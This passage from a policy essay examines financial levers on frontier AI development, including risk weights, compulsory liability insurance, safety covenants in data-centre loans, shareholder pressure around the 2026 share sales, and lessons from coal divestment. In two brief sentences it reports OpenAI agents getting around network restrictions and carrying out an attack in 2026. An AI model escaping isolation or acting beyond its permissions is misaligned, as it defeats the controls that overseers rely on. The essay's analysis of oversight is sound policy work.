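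Banks have often gamed their risk weights by choosing convenient assumptions, and developers could do the same when scoring autonomy and reach. Mehta would give evaluators standard scoring tables and make developers publish both their own score and the score from those tables.

A developer could also train a model with ten times the compute and keep the same score under the formula by cutting the model's reach by 90%. Scaling could then continue behind better isolation, which is safer only if the isolation holds, and OpenAI's agent got around its network restrictions in September 2026. Mehta partly deals with this weakness by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models. The autonomy score is harder to fix because it is relative, so if every developer's models become twice as autonomous, none of their scores change.

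The proposal could make internal use of AI safer and slow it during a surge, but it doesn't directly limit training. It would begin as a voluntary pilot, and the two American agencies Mehta suggests for running it can't require developers to report incidents. Mehta also acknowledges that supervisors might mistake rough estimates for measurements.

A related proposal on interest.co.nz would have regulators identify AI providers that the financial system can't do without. Those providers would have to show that they have backup systems, rather than hold capital. This would protect banks from an outage, but it wouldn't slow scaling, and the backups might require more data centres.

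### Banks have loss records, but AI has no catastrophes to count

Bank regulators can use past defaults to set capital requirements. Moody's has default records going back to 1920. Suppose a group of banks makes 10,000 similar loans a year for 20 years, and 2,000 of the 200,000 default. If the defaults are independent, the true default rate is probably between 0.96% and 1.04%. Defaults cluster in recessions, so the real range is wider, but regulators can still use it as a starting point.

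AI had caused no catastrophe in the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the yearly probability were constant, the highest value that would still leave a 5% chance of four quiet years is:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 53%

The record is therefore consistent with anything from almost no risk to a 53% chance of catastrophe each year. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected yearly loss could be anywhere from nearly zero to $530 billion. These ranges assume that evidence from 2023 models is at least somewhat relevant to 2027 models.

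Regulators could learn from near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. American nuclear regulators can use near misses to estimate the risk of reactor accidents because engineers know fairly well how a broken valve and a failed pump can combine to cause a meltdown. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI incident becomes a catastrophe, which undermines any reserve based on the probability of misalignment. Mehta's controls depend less on that probability, because a supervisor can require isolation without knowing it exactly, but someone still has to decide how much isolation is enough.

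### Compulsory liability cover

A developer that causes more damage than it can pay for leaves the victims with the rest of the bill. Compulsory insurance would guarantee that some money was available. The American nuclear industry has had such a scheme since 1957, under the Price-Anderson Act. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors share the extra cost, up to about $166 million per reactor:

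total cover = $0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16 billion

Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining damage. The American scheme has never faced a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, and it would cover only a tenth of Fukushima's total cost, which Japan's government estimated in 2023 at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion.

Sharing the cost gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, and an insurer owned by the utilities takes its findings into account. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, although government regulation also became stricter.

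Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act to encourage construction, because companies were unwilling to build reactors if they faced unlimited liability. A similar cap for AI could speed up scaling by letting developers take large risks while knowing the most they could have to pay. The researcher Cristian Trout nevertheless proposed one in 2024, arguing that insurers would monitor developers and push for stricter rules.

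A pool also works better with 95 reactors than with a handful of developers, because five developers would each have to promise $32 billion to cover a disaster as expensive as Fukushima. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The effect of compulsory insurance therefore depends on the amount required. Buying $1 billion of insurance would be a minor expense for a frontier developer, though the insurer's inspections might make the developer safer. If the law required $1 trillion and no insurer would sell the policy, developers would have to stop. Lawmakers would in effect be banning frontier AI without saying what a developer must do to make it safe.

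### Separating developers from data centres

Ramzanali proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would separate the companies that make models from those that own data centres. The original Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 made American banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. J.P. Morgan chose deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999.

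Separation would affect Google more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which already rent most of their compute. If Google had to spin off its AI developer, the new company could no longer rely on Google's advertising profits. It would have to raise money from investors, as OpenAI does, and a credit squeeze could slow it down. However, Google could then rent the same chips to the new company's rivals. Separation would probably slow the richest developers and help others catch up, but it would not directly affect how carefully any of them tested their models.

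Ramzanali would also ban suppliers from investing in their own customers if such deals helped to cause a crash. This would restrict funding much more than disclosure would. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell to OpenAI, provided most of the investment it announced in February 2026. Business partners, including several suppliers, provided more than a fifth of the money Anthropic raised in November. Ramzanali expects suppliers to pay the money out to their shareholders instead. Many of those shareholders might still invest it in AI, though they would spread it over more companies.

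Funding would already be scarce after a crash, so the ban would delay the recovery more than it would restrain the boom. But Ramzanali also wants governments to buy failed companies' data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud for researchers, which would keep many of the chips in use.

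## Could lenders and investors make safety a condition of funding?

Lenders and investors could write safety conditions into their contracts without any new law, but there is no public sign that they have done so for AI models. A condition in a data-centre loan would often bind the company building the data centre, which has no say in what its tenant trains, and enforcing the condition could cost the lender money. Investors deal with developers more directly, but a developer with plenty of willing investors can ignore those who object.

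### What lenders check now

Data-centre lenders mainly care whether tenants will pay their rent. Ares, a private credit firm, leases its sites in advance to hyperscalers with strong credit ratings, on 12- to 15-year terms with no right to leave early, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Most of Blackstone's data centres have initial leases of 15 to 20 years, and 96% of the companies it contracts with have investment-grade ratings.

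Lenders also look for anything that could delay the first payment. Moody's warns about late construction, late power and tenants who aren't ready to move in, and wants analysts to check whether a finished building is earning cash. *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) describes similar concerns among lenders in Asia. In the United States, local opposition has also made financing harder, according to *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026).

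No public AI loan, bond or share sale appears to include a condition on model safety, but most loan agreements are private and some could contain one. Investors have set other conditions. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. Investors can therefore change how a developer is run when enough money depends on it, although in this case they wanted a company that was easier to profit from.

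OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft is closer to a safety condition, because it let outsiders' judgement of a model affect a very valuable contract. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the two companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any claim that it had.

### How to write a safety condition

A lender could use any of four ordinary loan terms.

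| Term | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement before funds are released | The borrower gets no money until an evaluator approves the developer's safety plan | It has no force after the lender has paid out |
| Covenant | The borrower promises that safety testing will continue until it repays the loan | The lender may prefer to forgive a breach |
| Interest rate tied to a safety measure | The borrower pays more if the developer's safety score falls | A rich developer can afford the extra interest |
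| Right to stop further drawings | The lender withholds the next instalment after a serious failure | It may leave a half-finished building |

Banks already tie interest rates to outside ratings. In 2017 the Dutch bank ING and other lenders gave the electronics company Philips a €1 billion credit line whose rate depended on its sustainability rating. A lender to AI developers could use the safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The index also ranks developers, and in that edition Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A developer's grade would be a better basis for its interest rate than its rank, because a company can lose places just because its rivals improve.

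The interest rate would have to change a lot to matter. Adjustments in sustainability-linked loans are usually no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose banks lend $3.85 billion, or 70% of the estimated cost of the buildings and power supply, for the Kentucky campus that TeraWulf has leased to Anthropic. An adjustment of 0.1 points would change the interest by $3.85 million a year. By comparison, the developer in the earlier example gave up $1 billion in revenue for each month it held back a model.

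A right to stop drawings would put more pressure on the borrower. The clause might read:

> Before each drawing, and every six months until it repays the loan, the Borrower shall give the Lenders a certificate from the Independent Evaluator. The certificate must confirm that the Tenant has tested every model it trains at the Site using more than 10²⁶ operations and has fixed every serious failure the Evaluator found. If the Borrower provides no certificate within 60 days of the due date, the Lenders may refuse further drawings. If the Tenant is still training such a model at the Site after 60 more days, the Lenders may demand repayment.

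The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from California's SB 53. The clause would also need to define a serious failure, which is harder without an agreed measure of danger.

### Why the clause might not work

#### Checking compliance

Banks can't test AI models, but they already rely on outside experts. In a construction loan, an independent engineer often has to confirm that the builder has reached a milestone before the bank pays the next instalment. An AI evaluator could do the same for a loan to an AI developer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, the same access as its employees, according to JRJ's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

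METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that refused to issue a certificate might not be invited back, and it would know that billions of dollars depended on its decision. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. Lenders could reduce the pressure by choosing and paying the evaluator themselves.

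#### The wrong company makes the promise

TeraWulf would sign the loan agreement, but it doesn't decide what Anthropic trains. If Anthropic skipped a safety test, TeraWulf would breach a promise it had no power to keep. TeraWulf would need a matching promise from Anthropic in the lease and a right to cut off access to the site.

Lenders value leases that can't be ended early, so they would dislike one that let either side leave over a safety dispute. The lease could instead require Anthropic to keep paying rent while it suspended training. That would protect the lender, but Anthropic might prefer a landlord who asked for less. Anthropic could also move the training run to a site operated by Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

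Lenders who finance a developer's chips are more closely tied to the developer. The vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic depends directly on Anthropic's payments, so its lenders could have asked for safety conditions. But most of them have little reason to care what happens to Anthropic, because of Broadcom's guarantee.

#### Enforcing it costs the lender money

Suppose the banks have paid out $2 billion of TeraWulf's loan when the evaluator refuses a certificate. If they stop lending, the half-finished campus might sell for only $1.2 billion, and they would lose $800 million. If they forgive the breach, the campus opens and twenty years of rent can repay them. Most lenders would forgive it, perhaps for a fee.

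A single bank might be unable to enforce a safety condition strictly, because several banks usually share a large loan and the agreement lets those holding a majority of it, often two-thirds, waive most breaches for everyone. The condition would be most useful before the banks have lent any money, when they can still refuse without risking a loss.

### The Equator Principles

Banks have adopted a common standard before. In 2003 ten of them adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for the environmental and social effects of large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Well over a hundred financial institutions eventually adopted it. The code applies to project finance for projects costing at least $10 million, so it already covers some data centres. However, it deals with issues such as water, land and local communities, and has no rules about AI models.

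A bank puts the project into one of three categories, with Category A for projects that could do severe or irreversible harm. The borrower then has to assess the harm, consult people who live nearby and write a plan to reduce it, and an independent expert reviews this work. In the loan agreement, the borrower promises to follow the plan. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank first works with it to fix the problem, and can treat a continuing breach as a default.

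If most large lenders used the same AI clause, a borrower couldn't avoid it by going to another bank. The Equator banks took their standards from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, but AI lenders have no equally detailed standard to copy.

There is little good evidence on whether the principles changed projects. Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam found in 2007 that banks that adopted them were larger and had stronger social responsibility policies than those that didn't. Such banks might have lent more carefully anyway, and the comparison doesn't measure harm at the projects. Banks publish too little about individual loans for outsiders to check easily.

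The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 2005, while seeking loans, the company behind the Sakhalin II oil and gas project in Russia rerouted an undersea pipeline to protect a feeding ground of endangered grey whales, after a review by independent scientists. In 2006, ING withdrew from a controversial pulp mill in Uruguay, but other lenders, including the International Finance Corporation itself, financed the mill, and it opened the next year.

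The Dakota Access oil pipeline is a harder case for the principles' supporters. Most of the 17 banks behind its $2.5 billion loan had adopted them, but the Standing Rock Sioux tribe said that nobody had consulted it properly. The version of the principles then in force largely treated compliance with American law as sufficient. ING and two other European banks sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but the sales took no money away from the pipeline, and oil began to flow that year. The Equator banks later strengthened their rules on indigenous peoples.

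In March 2024 JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup left the Equator Principles, which Citigroup had helped found. They said they would keep their own environmental standards. A voluntary AI code could lose its largest lenders in the same way, and American banks would be especially important to it.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most AI proposals have asked for a report. In 2024, one asking Apple to explain its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. That December, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how it obtains data to train AI won about 36%. A proposal about AI data at Apple's February 2025 meeting won a much smaller share. Even a majority vote would usually not have bound the board.

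Shareholder proposals have even less chance of passing at two of the largest developers. Google's founders hold just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% at Meta, so they can defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. The SEC also made proposals easier to block in November 2025, when it said it would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot.

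Large funds can also write to companies directly. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2 trillion wealth fund, set out its position on AI in *Responsible artificial intelligence* (Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, 2023). It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be able to explain how their systems work, and managers to control the risks (Morrison, *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations*, 2023). The fund sent its views to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (Cyprus Mail, 2024).

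These expectations are about managing AI well, so a company could meet them while training larger models as fast as it can. The fund also wants to profit from AI. The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) reports that the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said companies that refused to engage with AI would show themselves to be "complete morons".

### Pressure on the 2026 share sales

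Investors have more influence just before a company sells shares, because it still needs their money. In May 2026, three public pension leaders whose funds together held more than $1 trillion objected to SpaceX's plans to give its managers unusual power (New York City Comptroller, *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost Raise Alarm*, 2026). Their concern was shareholders' rights, not xAI's models. SpaceX went ahead with its share sale the next month.

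One of the three, New York City's comptroller Mark Levine, went further in October and asked Anthropic to pause its offering until it had fully addressed the dangers it had described, including the pace of development. Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, but the city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened talks with him. Anthropic announced METR's new access the same week, but Amodei had promised it in September, so Levine can't take much credit for it.

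Levine repeated his warning in early November and also complained about weak shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). SOC Investment Group, which works with union-linked pension funds, asked the bank Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale and then urged possible buyers to be cautious. Anthropic went ahead with the sale later that month.

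On 18 November, the day before trading began, the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. The organisers also object that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills and, in February, dropped its commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

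The statement had no visible effect on demand. Investors paid the full offering price and also took the extra shares the banks had an option to sell. But this was a weak test of investor pressure. Large investors usually place their orders before the final day, and the signatories didn't ask anyone to refuse the shares. The published list of signatories includes the founders of two venture funds but no large pension fund or asset manager.

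Funds that track a stock index must hold the companies in it, so some will soon have to buy Anthropic's shares whatever their managers think of the company. Anthropic chose to list on Nasdaq partly because that makes it eligible for the Nasdaq-100. On 7 December, financial officials from five states asked Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, another index provider, to delay adding Anthropic, mainly because they worried that its share price could swing sharply (Stan 2026, *US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic’s index entry*). A delay would postpone the funds' purchases, but Anthropic already has the money from its offering.

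### What lenders and investors stand to lose

A lender can lose no more than it has lent, while a catastrophe would harm people who had nothing to do with the loan. Suppose a safety condition would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe in the coming year from 1% to 0.5%. The condition is worth $50 billion a year to the world:

value to the world = 0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion

The bank's share of that benefit is tiny. Banks that insure AI loans typically pass on 20–50% of the amount, at a price of 50–70% of the return they expect on the insured part, according to The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026). Suppose a bank lends $1 billion, expects to earn $20 million a year on it and insures half for 60% of the return on that half. Even if the catastrophe wiped out the whole loan:

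value to the bank = 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million

yearly profit from the loan = $20 million − 0.6 × $10 million = $14 million

If the condition drives the borrower to another bank, the first bank gives up $14 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million. Safety doesn't improve either, because the other bank funds the same data centre. If every bank set the condition, no other bank would fund the data centre without it, but each bank would still be tempted to drop it.

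Funds that own a small part of almost every listed company have a better reason to care. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called them "universal owners" in 2000 and argued that these funds can't escape the damage one company does to others, because they own the others too. If the catastrophe cut share prices everywhere by 10%, a fund with $1 trillion of shares would lose $100 billion. Halving the 1% risk would be worth $500 million a year to the fund, 200 times what it would be worth to the bank.

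But a universal owner also gains when AI makes other companies more productive. In this example, the fund loses money overall if the safety condition lowers the value of its shares by more than 0.05% a year. It would support cheap measures, such as outside testing, much more readily than a halt to training. Each fund would also prefer to let others press a developer, since all the funds benefit if the developer becomes safer.

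This calculation leaves out most of what a catastrophe would do to the fund's members, who could lose their health or their lives as well as their savings. In 2017, the economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate who signed the November statement, argued that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare and not just the market value of their shares. Under that principle, pension savers could choose a safer developer that earned less. To change a developer they already owned, they would still need enough votes, which they could not get at Anthropic while its founders control most of the votes.

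## Did steering capital away from fossil fuels work, and would it work for AI?

Refusing to fund fossil fuels worked best against coal. Coal companies whose banks stopped lending to them borrowed less and closed power plants sooner. Banks that made broader climate promises lent less to polluters, but this didn't cut the polluters' emissions. Selling shares in polluting companies barely changed their funding costs. Some companies that build data centres depend on lenders much as coal companies did, but the richest AI developers don't. Nobody can measure a model's danger as reliably as a power plant's emissions, either.

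### Four ways to redirect money

Divestment means selling the shares or bonds of companies an investor considers harmful. Universities, churches and pension funds began selling their shares in fossil fuel companies in the early 2010s. Banks have published exit policies, which are promises to stop funding certain activities, such as new coal mines. Many banks also joined alliances whose members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals from the air would balance any remaining emissions.

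Central banks and regulators can favour green lending too. Since 2021, China's central bank has lent cheaply to banks that fund clean energy, and in 2022 the ECB began to favour companies with lower emissions when it bought corporate bonds. A regulator could also lower the risk weight on green loans or raise it on loans to heavy polluters.

### Why coal companies couldn't replace their banks

In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) found 82 banks that published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. They scored each policy from 0 to 1 by the share of possible coal deals it banned. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out only new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays, which was also phasing out loans to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, scored 0.93.

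They then worked out how exposed each coal company was to its banks' policies:

exposure = sum over all its banks of (share of the company's past funding × strength of the bank's policy)

For example, a company that got 60% of its funding from a bank scoring 0.9 and 40% from one scoring 0.1 has an exposure of 0.58. The funding shares come from 2009–2013, before banks had these policies, so companies couldn't have chosen their banks with the policies in mind.

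The study covers 486 coal companies and compares borrowing among those of similar size in the same country. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) borrowed about 20% less a year. They didn't appear to make up the shortfall by finding new banks or selling shares. After 2015, a coal plant whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year than one whose owner had none. In 2020, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, called the company "really well supported" by its banks, but by 2023 he was finding it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside money.

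The total effect on the climate was small. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies prevented 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about six days of the world's emissions from energy. The 2024 version estimated one gigaton.

Coal was an unusually good target. Mines and power plants need large, long-term loans, and a new bank has to learn about a borrower before it will lend that much. Banks with exit policies had also supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt, so few large lenders remained. Green and Vallee contrast this with Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed some banks to drop customers such as payday lenders. A 2023 study by Sachdeva and colleagues found that the affected borrowers fully replaced their lost loans, because only a few banks had withdrawn.

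### Broad promises cut lending but not emissions

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets. Using data on 2,216 companies in many industries from 2013 to 2018, they compared companies that had previously borrowed from these banks with those that hadn't.

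After its bank joined, a company with emissions one standard deviation higher had 5.5% less debt than otherwise similar companies. Its bank debt fell by 10.4%, while its other debt hardly changed. Heavy polluters also invested less and shrank, but their emissions did not fall. They became more profitable, which suggests they dropped projects with low or distant returns instead of paying to pollute less. Their environmental ratings also improved, mainly because they disclosed and communicated more.

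This differs from the coal result partly because a coal exit policy specifies what the bank will not fund. A power company can respond by closing a coal plant, but a cement maker whose bank has made a general promise has no such obvious step. Banks may also do little to carry out their promises to change lending. Kacperczyk and Peydró cite work by Sastry and colleagues that found limited evidence that banks changed their lending after joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the largest of the climate alliances.

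Other studies differ on how much banks help. *Walking the Talk?* surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries and found that companies borrowing from banks with climate commitments were more likely to make green investments. But it also found that environmentally minded companies sought out such banks, so the banks may not have caused the investments. Gu, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Emissions and Credit Allocation*, found that greener Danish companies received more credit largely because they were growing. They found no sign that banks were actively guiding companies towards cleaner production.

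### Why selling shares does so little

When an investor sells shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, and the company neither receives nor loses any money. But if the sale lowers the share price, the company has to give up more of its future profit to raise the same amount from new shares.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect is. It depends on how much money ethical investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In a standard model of share prices, the effect is roughly:

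rise in required return ≈ market risk premium × share of companies avoided × (1 − correlation²) × x ÷ (1 − x)

Here x is the share of stock market wealth that ethical investors control, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe debt. If the premium is 6%, a quarter of companies are "dirty", the correlation is 0.93 and x is 2%, the required return rises by about 0.004 percentage points, close to the study's estimate of 0.0044. An increase of 0.0044 points would cost a company $440,000 a year on $10 billion of new shares.

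The effect is tiny because other investors see dirty and clean shares as close substitutes and will buy the dirty ones at a very small discount. Ethical investors would have to control 83% of the market to raise the required return by one percentage point in this example. Even with a trade group's much larger estimate of ethical investing, the required return rises by only 0.08 percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*.

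*Climate Capitalists* found some evidence of a larger effect. Between 2016 and 2023, as sustainable investing grew, green companies estimated their own cost of capital to be about one percentage point lower on average. The timing doesn't prove that investors caused the change, but managers who believe green projects are cheaper to fund may build more of them either way.

The coal and divestment results are compatible because the first concern bank loans and the second concern existing shares. A coal company that loses its bank doesn't get the money for its next plant unless another bank is willing to take the time to assess it. When shareholders of a listed company sell their shares, the company has already spent the money it raised by issuing them, and thousands of other investors can buy them within seconds.

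### Expensive money can make polluters dirtier

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that heavy polluters became dirtier when their funding costs rose. They compared the most polluting ("brown") and least polluting ("green") fifths of more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020. Green companies, many of them insurers and health-care firms, had so little pollution to cut that changes in their funding costs hardly affected it. After adjusting for revenue, the average brown company emitted 261 times as much as the average green one.

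Hartzmark and Shue explain that cleaner equipment usually costs a lot at first and pays off slowly, while a company short of money needs cash soon. Suppose a company can spend $100 million either to keep an old plant running, which would bring in $65 million a year for two years, or to buy cleaner equipment, which would bring in $29 million a year for five years. The table shows what each option is worth today.

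| Cost of capital | Old plant | Cleaner equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $121 million | $126 million |
| 15% | $106 million | $97 million |

If its cost of capital is 5%, the company buys the cleaner equipment, but at 15% the equipment is worth less than it costs, so the company keeps the old plant.

This result concerns emissions per dollar of revenue, so total emissions can still fall. If a company emits 10% more per dollar but its revenue shrinks by 20%, its total emissions fall by 12%. A coal plant that closes stops emitting, so the study doesn't contradict the findings on coal.

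### Capital rules can hit the wrong loans

No banking regulator has tried strong green or brown risk weights on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from theory. In *Green Capital Requirements*, Oehmke and Opp (2025) model a banking system with limited capital that lends to clean and dirty companies. They show that a higher capital requirement on dirty loans can reduce clean lending instead of dirty lending.

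Suppose a bank has $24 million of capital and three possible borrowers that each want $100 million. Lending to the two dirty borrowers is more profitable than lending to the clean one. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of each loan, it can fund all three. If the regulator raises the requirement for dirty loans to 12%, the two dirty loans use up all $24 million, and the bank drops the clean borrower because that loan earns the least. A lower requirement for green loans can increase dirty lending, because the bank may use the freed capital to lend to a polluter.

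The rules also have little effect if banks have capital to spare or if polluters can sell bonds instead of borrowing from banks. The regulator could cut the requirement for clean loans so far that banks prefer them, but then banks would have too little capital to absorb losses on those loans. Oehmke and Opp conclude that a carbon tax is the better tool, and that bank regulators should focus on financial stability if governments set the tax properly.

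They do find one indirect use for capital requirements. A government may avoid taxing carbon because the tax would ruin polluting companies and then the banks that lent to them. If banks already hold enough capital to survive those losses, the government can bring in the tax, and companies have a reason to prepare for it.

However, Dafermos and Nikolaidi (2021) simulated the whole economy in *How can green differentiated capital requirements affect climate risks?* and found that such rules could slow global warming. There is some real-world evidence on leakage from Brazil, where regulators in 2017 made large banks take environmental and social risks into account when assessing their capital. Miguel and colleagues (2024) found that these banks cut lending to the most exposed industries, while smaller, exempt banks lent them more.

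Esade's *Should "brown" bank loans be penalized or "green" loans supported?* describes how the EU asked its banking authority to study special risk weights for green loans. In 2023 the authority advised against introducing green or brown weights for the time being, and no large economy appeared to have a general one by late 2026. Hungary has allowed banks to hold less capital against some green loans since 2020.

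### The political reaction

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members started leaving after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. In October 2025, the remaining banks voted to close the alliance. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its work earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive (2025).

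American states also punished financial companies directly. A 2021 Texas law required state funds to sell their shares in financial companies that boycotted the energy industry, and the state added BlackRock to its list of such companies the next year. A companion law barred local governments from working with banks that restricted business with the gun industry, and several large banks left the state's bond market. Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated in 2022 that the banks' exit cost Texas cities $300–500 million in extra interest on bonds sold in the first eight months.

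In November 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest American index fund managers. The states accused the firms of using their shares in coal companies and their membership in climate groups to reduce coal production. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). The Texas Attorney General's Office announced that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported the states.

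Vanguard settled in February 2026. It paid $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, ESG Dive reports, and agreed that its American businesses would not join climate-focused investor groups. It also promised not to use divestment, or the threat of it, to change companies' behaviour, according to *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. BlackRock and State Street were still contesting the case that spring. Texas elected a new attorney general in November, so the state may change its position.

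The legal risk extends beyond coal. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on the investors who had put climate-minded directors on ExxonMobil's board. In the report, the agency warned that investors who act together to influence companies could face more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

A bank that adopts its own policy to slow AI takes less legal risk than banks that agree on one together, but the coal policies worked because most of the industry's lenders had them. If lenders agreed to reduce the supply of AI, their agreement would closely resemble what the states accuse the fund managers of doing to coal.

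### How frontier AI compares with coal

| | Coal | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 935 companies on the main campaign list | A few leading developers, and many companies that build for them |
| Reliance on banks | High, especially for new plants | Low for hyperscalers, high for neoclouds and other builders |
| Measure of harm | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | None that developers agree on |
| Profitability | Weak in countries where gas, wind and solar became cheaper | Uneven now, but investors expect rapid growth |
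| Likely replacement | Cleaner sources of power | Another developer's model, perhaps a less safe one |
| State support | Strong in China and India, weak in much of Europe | Strong in the United States, China and the Gulf |
| Public backing for limits | Decades of campaigning and the 2015 Paris Agreement | Many local campaigns against data centres, but no treaty |

#### Borrowers and banks

Lenders could monitor a few AI developers more easily than hundreds of coal companies. But those developers include the hyperscalers, which could keep building with their own cash, so an exit policy would mainly affect neoclouds and other builders that need outside financing.

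Carbon pricing had a similarly uneven effect on borrowers. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2024) found that when companies had to pay for their emissions, banks gave privately owned polluters shorter loans and charged them more, while listed companies' loans hardly changed. Nonbank lenders also played a larger part in the loans to privately owned polluters.

Banks could restrict more of AI companies' funding if they refused to sell the companies' bonds to investors as well as to lend to them. Coal exit policies typically cover both. Hyperscalers' bonds make up about half of the $1 trillion of AI debt, and if most large banks refused to sell them, hyperscalers would find it harder to spend more than they earn. But those banks would give up some of their largest customers, whereas coal was a small part of most banks' business.

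#### Measuring the harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so closing a tenth of coal plants achieves roughly a tenth of what closing them all would. But if the danger from AI comes from the single most capable model, a policy that stops nine out of ten developers could achieve almost nothing.

Lenders also respond most strongly to harm they can trace to the borrower itself. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that banks cut lending to companies with high emissions of their own, but not to those whose suppliers or customers had high emissions. A data-centre owner is like the second group, because any danger comes from the models its tenant trains.

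Restrictions on coal funding have to define which coal they cover. About 150 of the largest financial companies restrict funding for thermal coal, which power plants burn, but only 13 restrict funding for the coal used to make steel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coal’s Split Personality Blurs Compliance on Climate Finance* (2025). Restrictions on AI funding would be harder to define, because a mine usually produces coal of a known type, while the same AI chips can train a dangerous model in the morning and answer homework questions in the afternoon.

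#### Profits and replacements

An old coal plant may barely cover its costs, so losing a loan for repairs can force it to close. A new data centre with a signed tenant is worth much more to its owners, so they have more reason to accept a high interest rate or look for another lender.

Any source of power that replaces a closed coal plant is cleaner, but when an AI developer loses its funding, its customers can move to a rival that tests its models less carefully. To be sure of improving safety, lenders would therefore need to restrict every leading developer, or at least the least careful ones.

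#### Governments and the public

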